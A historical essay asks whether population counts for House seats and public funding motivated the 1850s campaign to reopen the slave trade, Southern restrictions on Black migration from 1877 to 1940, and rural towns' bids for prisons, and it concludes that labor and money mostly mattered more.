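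Pettigrew's discussion of births raised a more serious problem for anyone who wanted to enlarge the enslaved population. Traders had brought about 400,000 Africans to the United States, and by the 1850s the enslaved population was about 4 million. In Saint-Domingue, traders had landed 800,000 people between 1680 and 1776, and fewer than 291,000 were left. Pettigrew explained the difference by saying that American owners had to keep people alive because they could not cheaply replace them. He made American slavery sound much kinder than it was, and he overlooked the deadliness of sugar work and tropical disease. But if he was even partly right, cheap imports would have weakened owners' reasons to protect mothers and children, and the population would have grown by less than the number of people landed.

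### Moral objections and federal law

Adger defended slavery as good for both races but was horrified by the African slave trade. Writing as a religious editor in the *Southern Presbyterian Review*, he complained that the committee's majority treated slave-raiding wars and broken families as "supposed" evils. He cited a missionary who found that raids had destroyed all but one of more than a hundred towns in the Egba kingdom, in what is now Nigeria. Adger asked whether Southerners would become partners in such wars for the sake of cotton.

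He also worried about the South's reputation, because he thought the South could not win its argument with the North after giving up the moral ground. He saw no need for a larger enslaved population either. He wrote that natural growth would in time supply all the labor the South required, and that an excess of people was "a thing to be feared not coveted."

It is hard to tell how many white Southerners agreed with him. Pettigrew claimed that reopening the trade would not win a tenth of the vote in South Carolina. He then lost his seat in the legislature, which suggests that opposing the trade did not make him popular, though voters may have had other reasons. Du Bois thought supporters were a large minority across the South and perhaps a majority in the Gulf Coast states.

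Even a united South could not have repealed the federal ban without Northern votes. Spratt said importing enslaved people would give the South power in Congress, but the South needed that power first to make the imports legal. He hoped that Northern manufacturers who wanted cotton and shipowners who wanted business would supply the votes. He also argued that the Constitution had never given Congress the power to ban the trade. One minority report at Vicksburg was more realistic. It concluded that Congress was unlikely to repeal the ban, that the Supreme Court was unlikely to help, and that states could not ignore the law.

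Many of the campaign's supporters did not expect to stay in the Union. The historian Freehling (2015), in *william h freeling writes about*, argues that the movement belonged mainly to secessionists, although some opponents of secession also wanted to reopen the trade. He recommends Ronald Takaki's *A Pro-Slavery Crusade* (1971) as the best book on it. Yancey told the Montgomery convention that he favored immediate disunion. Extra seats in Congress would have been useless to a man who wanted his state to leave, so they can hardly have been the main attraction for such people. Spratt, by contrast, argued that imports might save the Union by restoring the South's power, but he was willing to let it break up if the North resisted.

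### The Confederate ban

In 1861 slaveholders wrote a constitution without Northern delegates. The Confederate constitution kept the three-fifths count for dividing seats among its states, so a state would still have gained seats by importing enslaved people. But it banned imports from Africa and required the Confederate Congress to enforce the ban.

Du Bois gives two reasons for the Confederacy's ban on importing enslaved people. The first seven states to secede needed Virginia and the rest of the Upper South to join them, and they needed help from Europe, where a government fighting for the slave trade would have found little support. The ban made an exception for people brought from the slaveholding states still in the Union. But another clause let the Confederate Congress ban that trade too, which gave Virginians who sold people to the cotton states a financial reason to join.

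Secession had also removed much of the political reason for imports. The South no longer had a Northern majority to overcome, and any seats that South Carolina gained would have come from other slave states. The framers of the Confederate constitution still counted enslaved people toward a state's seats, but they valued the alliance with the Upper South more than any seats that imports could add.

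Spratt protested that if the ban became permanent, "our whole movement is defeated." He argued that it would brand slavery as wrong and turn the border states toward abolition, and he predicted a second revolution to undo it. The Confederate government kept the ban. In January 1863 its secretary of state, Judah Benjamin, instructed diplomats to assure European governments that the Confederacy had no power to reopen the trade. He also told them to refuse any treaty clause about it, on the grounds that the states had withheld authority over the question from the government. Du Bois suspected that this allowed individual states to resume imports later.

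## Whether Southern states tried to keep disenfranchised Black residents, 1877 to 1940

Emancipation meant that each formerly enslaved Southerner counted as 1 person instead of 0.6 when seats in the House were apportioned. By 1877 white Democrats had regained control of every Southern state government, and over the next three decades they took the vote from nearly all Black residents, first by violence and fraud and later by poll taxes and literacy tests. The states still kept the House seats they received for counting those residents. Grimké, Cook and colleagues (1905), in *The Negro and the Elective Franchise*, pointed out how few voters now filled these seats. In the House elections of 1902, Mississippi cast 18,058 votes for eight seats, while Idaho cast 57,712 for one. The Fourteenth Amendment directs Congress to reduce the representation of a state that denies adult men the vote, but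 Congress has never done so.

In 1905, Edward Atkinson calculated that seven Southern states owed 26 of their 55 House seats to disenfranchised Black residents, according to a summary of his essay in the Mississippi Department of Archives and History's *Stone Collection*. White politicians in those states therefore had a strong reason to keep Black residents from leaving. Officials who wanted seats should have tried to keep everyone, including infants and grandparents, whereas those who wanted labor would have cared mainly about workers, especially between planting and harvest.

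### A complaint about seats in 1879

In the spring of 1879 at least 5,000 Black residents of Louisiana and Mississippi left the cotton districts along the river for Kansas. Runnion visited both states that year and described what he heard there in *The Negro Exodus*. A Black resident told him that people had worked for fourteen years since the war and were no better off. A "Bourbon," as people called the most conservative white Democrats, claimed that Northern politicians had sent agents to stir up the migration "with the purpose of reducing our basis of representation in Congress." Runnion reported that large numbers of unreconciled white Southerners believed this, though he expected Northern readers to find it preposterous.

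Some white Southerners therefore knew that they could lose House seats if Black residents left, and they resented it. But the man Runnion quoted was accusing Northerners of wanting the seats, and he did not say that white Southerners were holding people to keep those seats. The migration was also small relative to a House seat, which represented about 152,000 people after the 1880 census. Even 10,000 migrants, Runnion's highest estimate, amounted to only a fifteenth of a seat.

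Runnion thought people were leaving because of high rents, merchants who charged tenants double for goods on credit, and above all political terror. Armed whites whipped and killed Black men to stop them from voting or to control how they voted. Respectable planters and merchants took no part in this, but they tolerated it. The terror gave white Democrats control of the seats while driving away some of the people counted toward those seats. White leaders who cared about both political control and the population count apparently accepted the risk of losing residents.

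Black migration north also raised suspicions, but these concerned votes in the North rather than Southern seats in Congress. In 1880 Northern Democrats feared that Republicans were bringing in Black voters to win close states. Windom, in *The Exodus*, a speech to the Senate that June, mocked an Indiana senator for seeing something sinister in the arrival of a few hundred migrants from North Carolina. A similar rumor circulated in 1916, when the Memphis *Commercial Appeal* assured its readers that nobody was taking Black Southerners north to vote in November and explained that Northern industry was short of workers.

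### Laws against labor agents

Southern legislatures tried to stop migration mainly by restricting labor agents, whom the laws called emigrant agents. These agents advertised distant jobs, paid or advanced train fares, and sometimes paid off a worker's debt to his landlord. Many rural Black Southerners could not have traveled far without such help. *The Law and Economics of Post-civil War Restrictions on Interstate Migration* (Bernstein 1998) argues that the laws were meant to preserve a docile and cheap labor force. After failing to limit competition for workers by agreement among themselves, planters turned to the state, which could punish anyone who recruited their workers.

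Georgia required emigrant agents to have a license by 1877, thirteen years before Mississippi became the first state to rewrite its constitution to exclude Black voters. This timing suggests the law was not a response to the political value of disenfranchised residents. It is not conclusive, though, because violence had already kept many Black Georgians from voting.

In 1898 Georgia replaced the license with a tax. The tax was $500 for each county in which an agent did business, according to Justice Cobb's 1900 Georgia Supreme Court ruling in *Williams v. Fears*. At $12 a month, a farm hand would have needed more than three years to earn that much. Police arrested R. A. "Peg Leg" Williams, probably the most successful agent of his day, for working without paying the tax.

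Williams appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost. In *Williams v. Fears* (1900), the Court held that Georgia's tax on people who hired workers for jobs outside the state did not unconstitutionally interfere with freedom of movement or contract. It also held that Georgia did not deny equal protection by leaving people who hired for jobs inside the state untaxed. Georgia's declared purpose was to raise revenue, and the Court noted that nobody had raised the question of whether the tax was high enough to amount to a ban.

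Legislators could have focused on jobs outside Georgia to protect the state's count or to protect employers, since a worker who moved from one Georgia farm to another was still available to Georgia planters as a group. However, the tax applied only to hiring laborers, even though Georgia would have lost just as much representation if agents had resettled retired people or children.

The agents often worked for other Southern planters. In *Land of Hope*, his history of Black migration to Chicago, Grossman describes how between 3,000 and 5,000 people moved from eight Georgia counties to Mississippi at the end of 1899. Each House seat represented about 194,000 people, so the move shifted at most a fortieth of a seat from one white-controlled state to another, but Georgia planters lost thousands of workers to their competitors.

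Researchers disagree about how well the laws worked. Bernstein writes that the Supreme Court's decision led to a crackdown on agents throughout the South and trapped the poorest and most isolated workers. *Was the African American Great Migration Delayed by Outlawing Emigrant Agents?* (Prentice, Kónya and Prentice, 2019) compared neighboring states when only one had such a law and found no significant effect on migration. Grossman thinks white Southerners exaggerated the importance of agents. In an essay quoted on Black Quotidian, a website about Black newspapers, he suggests they did so because they could not imagine Black people as anything but passive participants in the migration. If the laws had little effect, they probably saved few seats, but we can't infer from this why legislators passed them.

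### Debt and the crop year

Debt kept people in place more directly. A tenant who borrowed food and supplies against his crop could be arrested if he left before paying, because Southern states enforced sharecropping contracts through criminal law. One Mississippi planter told an interviewer, "If he goes away, I just go and get him." Grossman explains that the easiest time to move was after accounts were settled around Christmas and before new loans began, which could be as early as February. Landlords had a reason to relax their hold in winter because the harvest was over, but a state trying to protect its population count had none, since a family counted the same all year.

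Many indebted tenants moved anyway, either by slipping away or, more often, by finding a new landlord who would take over the debt. Most moves were short because merchants and landlords elsewhere would not lend to strangers. The short moves helped keep people in the state's population count, but this looks like a by-product of a system for securing loans and labor. Plantation counties also did not always need to keep their residents to keep power within the state. Alabama, for example, did not reapportion its legislature between 1901 and the 1960s, so a county kept its legislative seats even if half its population left.

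### The crackdown of 1916 and 1917

The First World War cut off immigration from Europe, and Northern employers who had refused to hire Black workers began to recruit them. About half a million Black Southerners went north between 1916 and 1919, in the first years of the Great Migration. Southern officials at first expected the migrants to come back. When they didn't, cities raised the license fees for labor agents. Jacksonville, Florida, charged $1,000, and Macon, Georgia, charged $25,000 and also required recommendations from ten ministers, ten manufacturers and 25 businessmen.

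Police tried to stop the migrants too. In Savannah they surrounded the railroad station and arrested more than 100 Black people, including four carpenters who were waiting for a contractor to take them to a job near the city. The court released everyone. In Greenville, Mississippi, police dragged passengers off trains, and in Hattiesburg a ticket agent refused to sell migrants tickets until his superiors intervened. The mayor of New Orleans asked the president of the Illinois Central Railroad to stop carrying Black passengers north. The president replied that the migration worried him as well, but that a railroad could not legally turn them away.

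In September 1916, Montgomery, Alabama, passed an ordinance punishing anyone who persuaded a person to leave the city to work as a laborer "at any other place." It covered even a job on a farm in the next county, which would not have affected Alabama's seats in Congress, and this shows that officials were worried about losing workers. In Columbus, Mississippi, courts convicted people of enticing workers to Arkansas. One commentator defended the convictions as "only an effort to protect Mississippi employers from Arkansas planters."

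Newspapers that wanted Black residents to stay also cited the need for labor. The Macon *Telegraph* wrote of Black labor, "If we lose it, we go bankrupt." The *Enquirer-Sun* of Columbus, Georgia, called Black workers "an economic necessity to the South" and urged landlords to pay them fairly. It also complained that Southern farmers had rejected European immigrants to preserve "the pure blood of the South." Immigrants added to the count too, so a state worried about its representation could have recruited them long before 1916 and gained labor as well.

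The timing also fits a labor shortage. Savannah's police made their mass arrests in August 1916, just before the cotton harvest and more than three years before the next census. Employers were already paying more. In some Georgia towns, laborers who had earned 80 cents a day before the migration were soon earning at least $1.50, which came to at least $175 more a year for a man who worked 250 days. Wartime inflation accounted for some of the increase, but employers still had far more at stake in wages than in representation. After the 1910 census there were about 211,000 people to a House seat, so a seat would have had to be worth about $37 million a year for one resident's share to be worth $175.

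When force failed, employers tried persuasion. One Mississippi planter bought 28 Ford cars to sell to his tenants on easy terms. In Bolivar County, a committee of twelve white and five Black men blamed the migration on mobs, insecurity before the law, dishonest farm settlements and poor schools. A meeting there agreed to put $25,000 toward an agricultural high school. These concessions would also have helped preserve the state's population count, but the meeting's purpose was to find a way to keep workers.

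Apart from the man Runnion quoted in 1879, there is very little evidence that white Southerners objected to migration because they would lose seats, and even he did not admit to a plan to keep people from leaving. Legislative debates and local newspapers may well contain other complaints like his. But employers' need for workers explains whom the laws covered, when officials enforced them, and why officials also tried to stop people from moving between Southern states.

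### White Southerners who wanted Black residents to leave

If House seats had been a major concern, South Carolina's politicians should have been among the most determined to keep Black residents. In 1890 the state had about 689,000 of them, a majority of its population and enough to account for four of its seven seats. Yet that year Matthew Butler, one of the state's senators, started a national debate with a bill to give federal aid to Black people who would emigrate to Africa, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Butler, Matthew Calbraith*. *Busy Day in Congress*, a newspaper report, describes his speech on the matter in January, less than five months before the census. *Fifty-first Congress*, another report from that month, records a speech for the bill by Senator Morgan of Alabama.

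Congress did not pass the bill, and Butler may not have expected it to. Because he was a senator, a smaller population count would not have threatened his own seat. But he publicly proposed sending away people who accounted for more than half of South Carolina's House seats.

Many white Southerners still welcomed Black migration a generation later, after disenfranchisement had removed most of the threat from Black voters. The New Orleans *Times-Picayune* reported that Southern papers and residents hoped the migration would end Black majorities in many districts and in South Carolina and Mississippi. Several South Carolina papers, led by the Columbia *State*, said they were glad the state was losing what they considered an excess of Black residents. But the *State* also cared about labor, and warned that white Southerners would have to treat Black workers justly if they wanted them to stay.

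The Nashville *Banner* hoped that a white newcomer would arrive for each Black resident who left. That exchange would have left the count unchanged, so some who favored Black migration may have seen no conflict with their state's representation. But the *Banner* also recalled that Jeff Davis, a former governor of Arkansas, had pardoned Black convicts on condition that they move to Massachusetts. Davis was sending away people the state already held, without anyone coming to replace them.

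Elsewhere whites drove their Black neighbors out by force, a practice known as whitecapping. Grossman cites a report that whites forced 2,500 Black people out of two Georgia counties in 1917. During the same period, Georgia police were arresting people for trying to leave. In 1920 Ku Klux Klan members posted notices near one Georgia town telling Black residents they could no longer live between the river and the Blue Ridge Mountains. The *Tifton Gazette* complained that Georgians had let mobs drive Black people out of whole sections of the state with hardly any effort to catch those responsible.

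The officials who would have worried about apportionment did not carry out these expulsions, and some of the victims probably resettled in the same state. Even if all 2,500 had left Georgia, it would have lost just over a hundredth of a House seat. The location of the expulsions is stronger evidence. Grossman notes that whitecapping occurred mostly outside the plantation districts, and that mobs drove out few people in areas with large Black populations. He also finds that white resistance to migration weakened in the Southeast as the land wore out and planters needed fewer workers. A resident of the Georgia mountains added as much to the state's count as a resident of its cotton counties, but only the cotton counties depended on Black labor.

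### The seats lost after the 1930 census

For years the Great Migration did not reduce the South's representation in the House. Congress failed to reapportion after the 1920 census, partly because members from states that stood to lose seats resisted, so the South kept the seats assigned to it after 1910. Those members wanted to protect their states' representation, but delaying a bill was much easier than keeping hundreds of thousands of people from moving.

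Georgia lost two of its twelve House seats in the reapportionment after the 1930 census, and Alabama, Mississippi, South Carolina, Tennessee and Virginia lost one each. Texas gained three seats, Florida and North Carolina gained one each, and Arkansas and Louisiana kept the same number. Together, the eleven former Confederate states fell from 104 seats to 102.

Black migration was only part of the reason for the lost seats. Nearly a million Black Southerners moved north in the 1920s, after an earlier half million. At about 281,000 people per seat, the combined 1.5 million equaled 5.3 seats. But Georgia's Black population fell by only about 135,000 in the 1920s, the equivalent of half a seat. White people were also leaving the countryside, and states such as California and Michigan were growing much faster. Iowa, which had few Black residents, also lost two seats.

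There is little sign that these losses changed how Southern states treated Black residents. The states did not restore the vote or make a new effort to prevent migration for the sake of the 1940 census. But the Depression left fewer Northern jobs to draw people away, so the lack of new restrictions is weak evidence by itself. Stronger evidence comes from landowners, many of whom evicted tenants they no longer needed after the federal government began paying them in 1933 to plant less cotton. A landowner still collected his payment if an evicted family left the state, even though the move reduced the population counted toward the state's representation.

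## Why rural towns competed for prisons

During the 1980s and 1990s, many small American towns tried to persuade state governments and private companies to build prisons there, though most would have protested a generation earlier. Because the census counts inmates at the prison, a new prison gave the surrounding district more political weight and the town a larger share of public money. The towns' bids may show what they hoped to gain.

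### The building boom

State and federal prisons held 316,000 people in 1980 and 739,000 in 1990. In *Prisons, Population, and Jobs in Nonmetro America*, the government demographer Calvin Beale counted 213 prisons that opened in nonmetropolitan areas between 1980 and mid-1991, compared with only 82 in the 1960s and 1970s combined. By 1991 these areas had 23 percent of the country's population and 44 percent of its prisoners.

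Rural prisons then began opening faster. *Building a Prison Economy in Rural America* (Tracy Huling, 2002) reports, from Beale's later figures, that 245 prisons opened in rural areas and small towns from 1990 to 1999, an average of one every fifteen days. By the end of the decade, these prisons held about 235,000 inmates and employed 75,000 people.

Beale thought the prison population grew at first because the baby-boom generation had reached the ages at which people are most likely to go to prison. For the growth after 1980, he gave more weight to rising crime, especially drug crime, and to tougher sentencing. To house these prisoners, states preferred large sites with room to expand, which were easier to find in the countryside, and cities usually did not want prisons. On this account, the towns were competing over where prisoners would go, while the number of prisoners depended on the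 population's age, crime and sentencing.

In nonmetropolitan counties that gained a prison, new inmates made up nearly half of all population growth in the 1980s. Prisoners of the Census' *Prison expansion made 56 counties with declining populations appear to be growing* gives the example of Jones County, Texas, which lost 355 residents during the 1990s but grew by 26 percent in the 2000 census because the state had sent 4,650 prisoners there.

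### What towns offered and what they said they wanted

*Praying for Prisons* (Welch, 1991) reports that 50 Texas towns sent proposals to the state's prison department. Their incentives included country club memberships for wardens and longhorn cattle for the prison grounds. A town in Illinois bought television time for a rap song aimed at legislators. *Big Prisons, Small Towns* (King, Mauer and Huling, 2003) describes an offer from Abilene, Texas, worth more than $4 million. The offer included a 316-acre site, the use of a private plane, and over 1,100 acres of farmland that could produce $500,000 worth of cotton a year.

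Smaller places offered what they could to attract a prison. Altamont, New York, set aside 100 acres, and nearby Antwerp applied for a $600,000 federal grant to rebuild its water supply. In Rush City, Minnesota, residents and businesses donated $700,000 toward land, and the city added $40,000.

Officials usually said they wanted jobs. Stanley, Wisconsin, a town of 1,898 people, bid for a prison that was to employ about 400, with a payroll of $15.5 million a year. Its mayor, David Jankoski, told the journalist Douglas Clement for *Big house on the prairie* (2002) that Stanley had begun to lose people and business "as farming fell off" and needed something to revive it. A private developer built the prison before finding a buyer, and it stood empty for a year and a half until the state bought it for $75 million.

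When officials like Jankoski worried about population, they meant workers and families moving away. The head of the jobs authority in Pembina County, North Dakota, hoped that a 500-bed prison would slow the county's decline by creating 200 to 250 steady jobs. He did not propose replacing the lost residents with inmates, although the census would have counted 500 of them.

Appleton, Minnesota, built its own prison in the early 1990s. The town's coordinator, Bob Thompson, was looking for something to replace agriculture. He had already tried to attract a casino and a furniture manufacturer, according to the Brennan Center's *When A Small Town's Private Prison Goes Bust* (2017). Neither would have brought inmates to count, so Thompson was evidently looking for almost any kind of employer. Beale noted that small towns in the 1960s had most wanted a two-year state college. He concluded in a later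 article, *Rural Prisons*, that "economic need is the driving force" when towns accept prisons. He also mentioned communities that had voted against prisons, often attractive places whose newer residents did not need the work.

These were mostly public statements meant to win over nervous neighbors, and jobs were the obvious argument. But a mayor would have had little reason to hide an interest in extra state aid, since residents would have welcomed that too. An interest in extra votes might have been more embarrassing to admit.

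### Which towns got prisons

In *Mapping prison proliferation* (2010), the sociologist John Eason compared rural towns that got prisons in the 1990s with those that did not. He was testing a common view of the prison boom, that poor white towns with high unemployment were profiting from the imprisonment of Black and Hispanic people. His data covered 176 new prisons and 13,155 rural places. He used the 1990 census to describe each town before any prison arrived, then estimated how each characteristic affected a town's odds of getting one. Because only 1.3 percent of the towns got a prison, he used a form of regression designed for rare events.

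| Average in 1990 | Rural towns | Towns that got a prison in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4,092 | 5,484 |
| White | 87% | 73% |
| Black | 6% | 15% |
| Hispanic | 3% | 10% |
| Below the poverty line | 18% | 23% |
| Unemployed | 7.9% | 8.5% |

About two-thirds of the new prisons were in the South, where rural towns are poorer and have more Black residents. But when Eason compared towns within the same state and held their other characteristics constant, poorer towns were still more likely to get a prison, up to a certain level of poverty. Towns with larger Black or Hispanic populations were also more likely to get one. The unemployment rate made no measurable difference.

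The poverty result fits what officials said about economic need. The unemployment result is harder to explain if towns simply wanted jobs, but the unemployment rate leaves out people who have badly paid work or have stopped looking for any, and poor towns have many of both.

Having an older prison within ten miles was one of the strongest predictors of getting a new one. Eason estimated that it multiplied a town's odds by about six, but he warned that his data on older prisons were not accurate enough to explain anything. The pattern is consistent with Huling's account of prison towns that could not attract other industries and lobbied for more prisons instead.

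Eason's method can't isolate what the towns wanted, because a prison's location reflects the state's choice as well as the town's, and he had no list of towns that had bid and lost. It also can't test whether towns wanted inmates for the money that came with a larger count. One test would be whether towns competed harder in states that share more revenue by population, but Eason compared towns within the same state, which removed the differences between states.

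### Whether the jobs arrived

Crowley County, Colorado, won a state prison that opened in 1987. The county's population rose by 958 between the 1980 and 1990 censuses, and the prison held 972 inmates in 1991, so inmates seem to account for nearly all the growth. Most of the staff preferred to live in Pueblo, the nearest city, and drive to work. People Beale interviewed in the county in 1992 were disappointed by how few jobs had gone to local residents, and some had lost money on mobile home parks for employees who never came. Still, the county's sales tax receipts had risen significantly in each of the previous three years.

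Other towns had similar complaints. Huling cites research by Ruth Gilmore showing that, on average, residents of California towns with new state prisons got less than 20 percent of the prison jobs. In Malone, New York, a prison that opened in 1999 brought 750 jobs, but experienced guards from elsewhere had first claim on them. A village official told a reporter that Malone got fewer than 100 of them.

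King and colleagues, writing for The Sentencing Project, a group that campaigns for criminal justice reform, looked for wider benefits in 14 rural counties of New York. Seven had gained prisons since 1982, and the other seven had never had one. They compared unemployment and income in the two groups from 1976 to 2001 and found no significant difference:

| | Counties with new prisons | Counties without prisons |
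|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, 1982–1988 | fell 42% | fell 44% |
| Unemployment rate, 1988–1992 | rose 64% | rose 55% |
| Unemployment rate, 1992–2001 | fell 41% | fell 38% |
| Income per person, 1982–2000 | rose 132% | rose 141% |

The income figures may make the prison counties look worse than they were. Inmates earn almost nothing, so counting them as residents lowers average income. If the official figures included them, new inmates equal to about 4 percent of the population would account for the whole income gap. The unemployment figures exclude prisoners, who are not in the labor force, and they also show no advantage for these counties.

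Eason's *Prisons as Panacea or Pariah?* (2017) later reached a more favorable conclusion from much more evidence. It matched all 1,663 US prisons with the places where they stood and compared rural towns that built prisons in three periods with towns that did not. Eason excluded prisoners from the analysis and tried to account for the fact that struggling towns were more likely to build prisons.

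The effects depended heavily on when the prison was built. Prisons built from 1969 to 1978 raised the median home value by more than $7,300. In the South they also raised median family income by over $4,300 and reduced poverty by around 2 percent. Towns that built from 1979 to 1988 benefited little, and their poverty may have risen slightly. Those that built from 1989 to 1998 had slightly lower unemployment but no improvement in poverty or income. Eason argued that the later prisons protected towns from a worse decline, an effect that would not show up in a study that measured only growth.

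The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because New York's prison boom began in 1982, after the period in which Eason found clear gains. Only 185 of the 1,140 prisons that opened between 1970 and 2010 opened in the 1970s, so most towns competed for prisons after the gains had been greatest.

The towns may still have wanted prisons for the jobs, even though the results were disappointing. Local officials had mostly heard forecasts, often from people who built or sold prisons. In Stanley, the developer paid for an analysis predicting that the prison would indirectly create another 319 jobs. But inmates added to a town's population even if every guard lived elsewhere, so money tied to population might have been a more dependable benefit to the town government than the prison's payroll.

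### What an inmate was worth to a town

Many state and federal programs distribute money by population. In a typical revenue-sharing scheme, a state divides part of its tax receipts among its towns according to how many residents each has. Counting an inmate as a resident raises a town's share, mostly at the expense of other towns, because the inmate adds almost nothing to the taxes collected.

Minnesota officials told Clement that the census brought in $200 to $300 of federal funding per resident each year. At that rate, Rush City's prison would have brought in $190,000 to $285,000 a year when full, with 950 inmates. If the city had received all of it, the money would have covered the $740,000 spent on land within four years. The funding alone could therefore have given a town a reason to bid for a prison. But when the prison was two-thirds empty, Rush City's administrator talked about the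 80 to 100 more jobs it would bring once it filled.

Stanley's expected payroll was about $10,000 for each of its roughly 1,500 inmates. Even if only a fifth went to residents, they would have earned about $2,000 per inmate, several times the federal funding per person in Minnesota. Wages therefore mattered more than such funding to the people of a prison town, but a town government collects only a fraction of those wages in taxes, while it can spend state aid directly.

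Some officials in prison towns did not know about this money. *Census seen as captive to jail population loophole said to skew funds* (Rodriguez, 2001) quotes Henry Rausch, the mayor of Coxsackie, New York, a village with about 2,800 inmates. Asked about the benefits of counting them, he said, "I wasn't aware of it and I'm the mayor," and added that he would not try to change the rule if it helped. He can hardly have supported the prisons for this reason, though earlier officials may have known about the money.

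Grant applicants were better informed. The surrounding county's planning director told *Newsday* that the inmates made Coxsackie "more competitive" for federal money because they raised its population and lowered its median income (Dowdy 2000, *Prisoner count tips census scales*). He was probably wrong about the median, since the Census Bureau told Rodriguez that it left inmates out of median household income and included them only in income per person.

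Boyce Sherwin, Malone's director of community development, said that population and income had counted for 150 of the 600 points on federal grant applications. The town had won up to 18 grants of $200,000 to $400,000 since the 1990 census, and he credited the inmates with helping to make it eligible. But he told another reporter that the prisons were degrading the town.

Illinois officials advertised the additional government money a prison would bring. *Prisoners, Politics, Money and the Census*, in Prison Legal News, quotes a spokesman for the state's prison department who called it "one of the sidebar selling points of a prison," especially in a small community. Some towns that bid in Illinois therefore knew about the money, but the state treated it as secondary.

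The money could also be smaller than it looked. Prisoners of the Census' *Prison town says census count cost funds* argues that the effect on funding in prison towns tends to be minor, because many programs use narrower measures than total population. Federal aid for low-income schools, for example, depends on the number of poor children. Counting inmates even costs some towns money. Anamosa, Iowa, pays the county dump a higher fee because the fee is based on a population that includes prisoners. This concession is credible because the website belongs to the Prison Policy Initiative, whose campaign against prison gerrymandering gave it good reason to exaggerate the money.

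### Florence, Buckeye and Gila Bend

The money mattered most in Arizona, which divides a large amount of state revenue among its towns according to population. Florence, a desert town southeast of Phoenix, had more than 17,000 prisoners and 7,800 other residents at one point in the recession years after 2008. Its deputy town manager said in HuffPost's *Private Prisons Profit From Immigration Crackdown, Federal And Local Law Enforcement Partnerships* that more than 40 percent of the town's general fund came from state revenue related to housing inmates. The town had used that revenue to build skate parks, dog parks and Little League fields.

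Florence worked to get this money. *Local officials tell prisoners*, from Prisoners of the Census, reports that the town "aggressively annexed the prisons" to claim their population. It also paid the Census Bureau thousands of dollars to count its residents again in the mid-1990s, so that inmates in new prisons would bring in revenue before the 2000 census.

In the late 1990s, an Arizona law let towns annex prisons on government land within 15 miles of their borders. Gila Bend and Buckeye, two towns west of Phoenix, then competed to annex an adult prison and a juvenile prison that already stood between them. Buckeye won the site, which its town manager described as "sitting in the middle of nowhere."

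Sources disagree on how much Buckeye gained. Huling reports $600 per inmate a year and over $10 million for the decade, while Prison Legal News reports $285 per inmate and a total of $1.3 million. If that total is annual, both sources put the gain at between $1 million and $1.3 million a year and differ mainly on the number of inmates.

The annexation is good evidence that a population count can motivate a town by itself. Buckeye did not have to build anything, and the existing prison jobs would have stayed where they were, so the obvious reason to want the inmates was the money that came with them. However, the competition did not move any prisoners.

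The annexation also gave Buckeye's voters no additional weight in the state legislature. States build legislative districts from small census areas, and the inmates lived in the same areas before and after the town moved its border. A town that wanted more political weight there would have gained nothing by annexing a prison.

A similar dispute broke out in Michigan after the 2000 census recorded some prisoners in the wrong places. Officials in Marquette estimated that the city would lose $250,000 in state aid if the census assigned its prison inmates to a neighboring township.

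In January 2020, Arizona's governor announced plans to close the state prison in Florence. AZPM's *Town of Florence assessing impact of possible prison closure* reports that the town received about $400 in shared revenue for each inmate. It expected to lose $1.3 million a year, about a tenth of its budget, if more than 3,500 inmates left. In a statement quoted in Tucson Weekly (2020), the town mentioned the prisoners before the jobs and referred to "the loss of these residents." An official later raised the estimate to $2.5 million by including spending by the prison and its employees, according to El Inde's *Prison closure leaves Florence residents uncertain about town’s future*.

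The state closed the prison anyway. The Town of Florence's *Florence Forward*, which presents a proposed sales tax, says the closure reduced the town's population by about 3,000, or 10 percent, and its revenue by more than $3 million. The revenue figure includes road funds and may cover several years.

Florence had a financial reason to want a large prison population, and its officials said so. But they could not keep the prison open, let alone fill it. Nor did the closure change the number of prisoners in the state, since the plan was to move the inmates to other prisons.

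### Whether any town wanted the votes

None of the towns described here appears to have sought a prison to gain political weight, and a prison would have given them little. Within a town, the prison ward's extra weight comes at the expense of the other wards, so the residents as a whole gain nothing on their own council. The prison ward's councilman might benefit, but he would need the rest of the town to support the bid.

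A town could hope for more influence in the state legislature from a prison, but the effect was small. Wisconsin had about 5.4 million people in 2000 and 99 Assembly seats, or roughly 54,000 people per seat. Stanley's 1,500 inmates would have made up less than 3 percent of a district. The district's other residents would have shared the extra voting weight, and most of them lived outside Stanley.

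Gulf County, Florida, had something closer to a dispute about votes. In 2000, 2,574 of its 13,332 people were prisoners. State legislator Bev Kilmer said she and others had worked hard to bring prisons to her district because its economy was slow. After the census, the county commissioners had to redraw their own districts, and the state's attorney general said counties must include prisoners. Nathan Peters, a Black commissioner, refused to include them, arguing that inmates paid no taxes and could not vote. Billy Traylor, a white commissioner with a prison in his district, wanted them counted.

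Peters accused Traylor of wanting a constituency that could not vote, and Traylor accused Peters of trying to keep white voters out of his district. If Peters was right, Traylor valued inmates because they counted toward his district's population. But the prisons were already there, and Kilmer gave economic reasons for bringing them. Peters and several other commissioners were also willing to leave the inmates out of the count, which suggests that the county as a whole did not value them as a source of political power.

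### States that sent their prisoners away

State governments had more control than any town over the number and location of prisoners, yet some sent inmates to other states, which lowered their own population counts. Around 2000, Wisconsin was paying to house about 4,000 prisoners in other states because its own prisons were full. Mark Green, a Wisconsin congressman, estimated that losing them from its count cost the state $5 million to $8 million a year in federal grants, and he feared Wisconsin could also lose one of its nine House seats. In 1999 he proposed a bill to count such prisoners in their home states, but it failed.

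Connecticut's figures show why a state might accept such losses. Prison Legal News reports that Connecticut paid Virginia $11 million a year to hold 477 prisoners, or about $23,000 each. Connecticut expected to lose $2.8 million in federal funds over ten years because the prisoners would count toward Virginia's population, or less than $600 per prisoner each year. A state that imprisoned one more person to increase its federal funding would spend far more than it gained.

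Buying the Stanley prison gave Wisconsin a chance to bring home more than 1,000 prisoners held in other states, and Clement says this helped persuade some legislators. They may have had the census in mind, but they could also have wanted to keep prisoners closer to their families or stop paying other states to hold them.

The number of prisons a state builds is also a poor guide to the share of its people it imprisons. Eason points out that Louisiana had the highest imprisonment rate in the world but only 16 prisons, with an average of 2,500 inmates each. Texas had 121 prisons, averaging 826 inmates each, so its towns had many more to compete for.

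### Immigration detention

Rural counties have also sought facilities for immigrants in federal custody. The Texas Tribune's *Tom Barry on Border Immigrant Detention Facilities* (2010) describes Reeves County, in western Texas, which had 13,300 residents and a large prison for immigrants. County officers there and elsewhere, when asked whether such deals were wise, often answered that they brought "money for nothing." The article calls that answer naive and describes a riot over medical care in which inmates set fire to the Reeves County prison.

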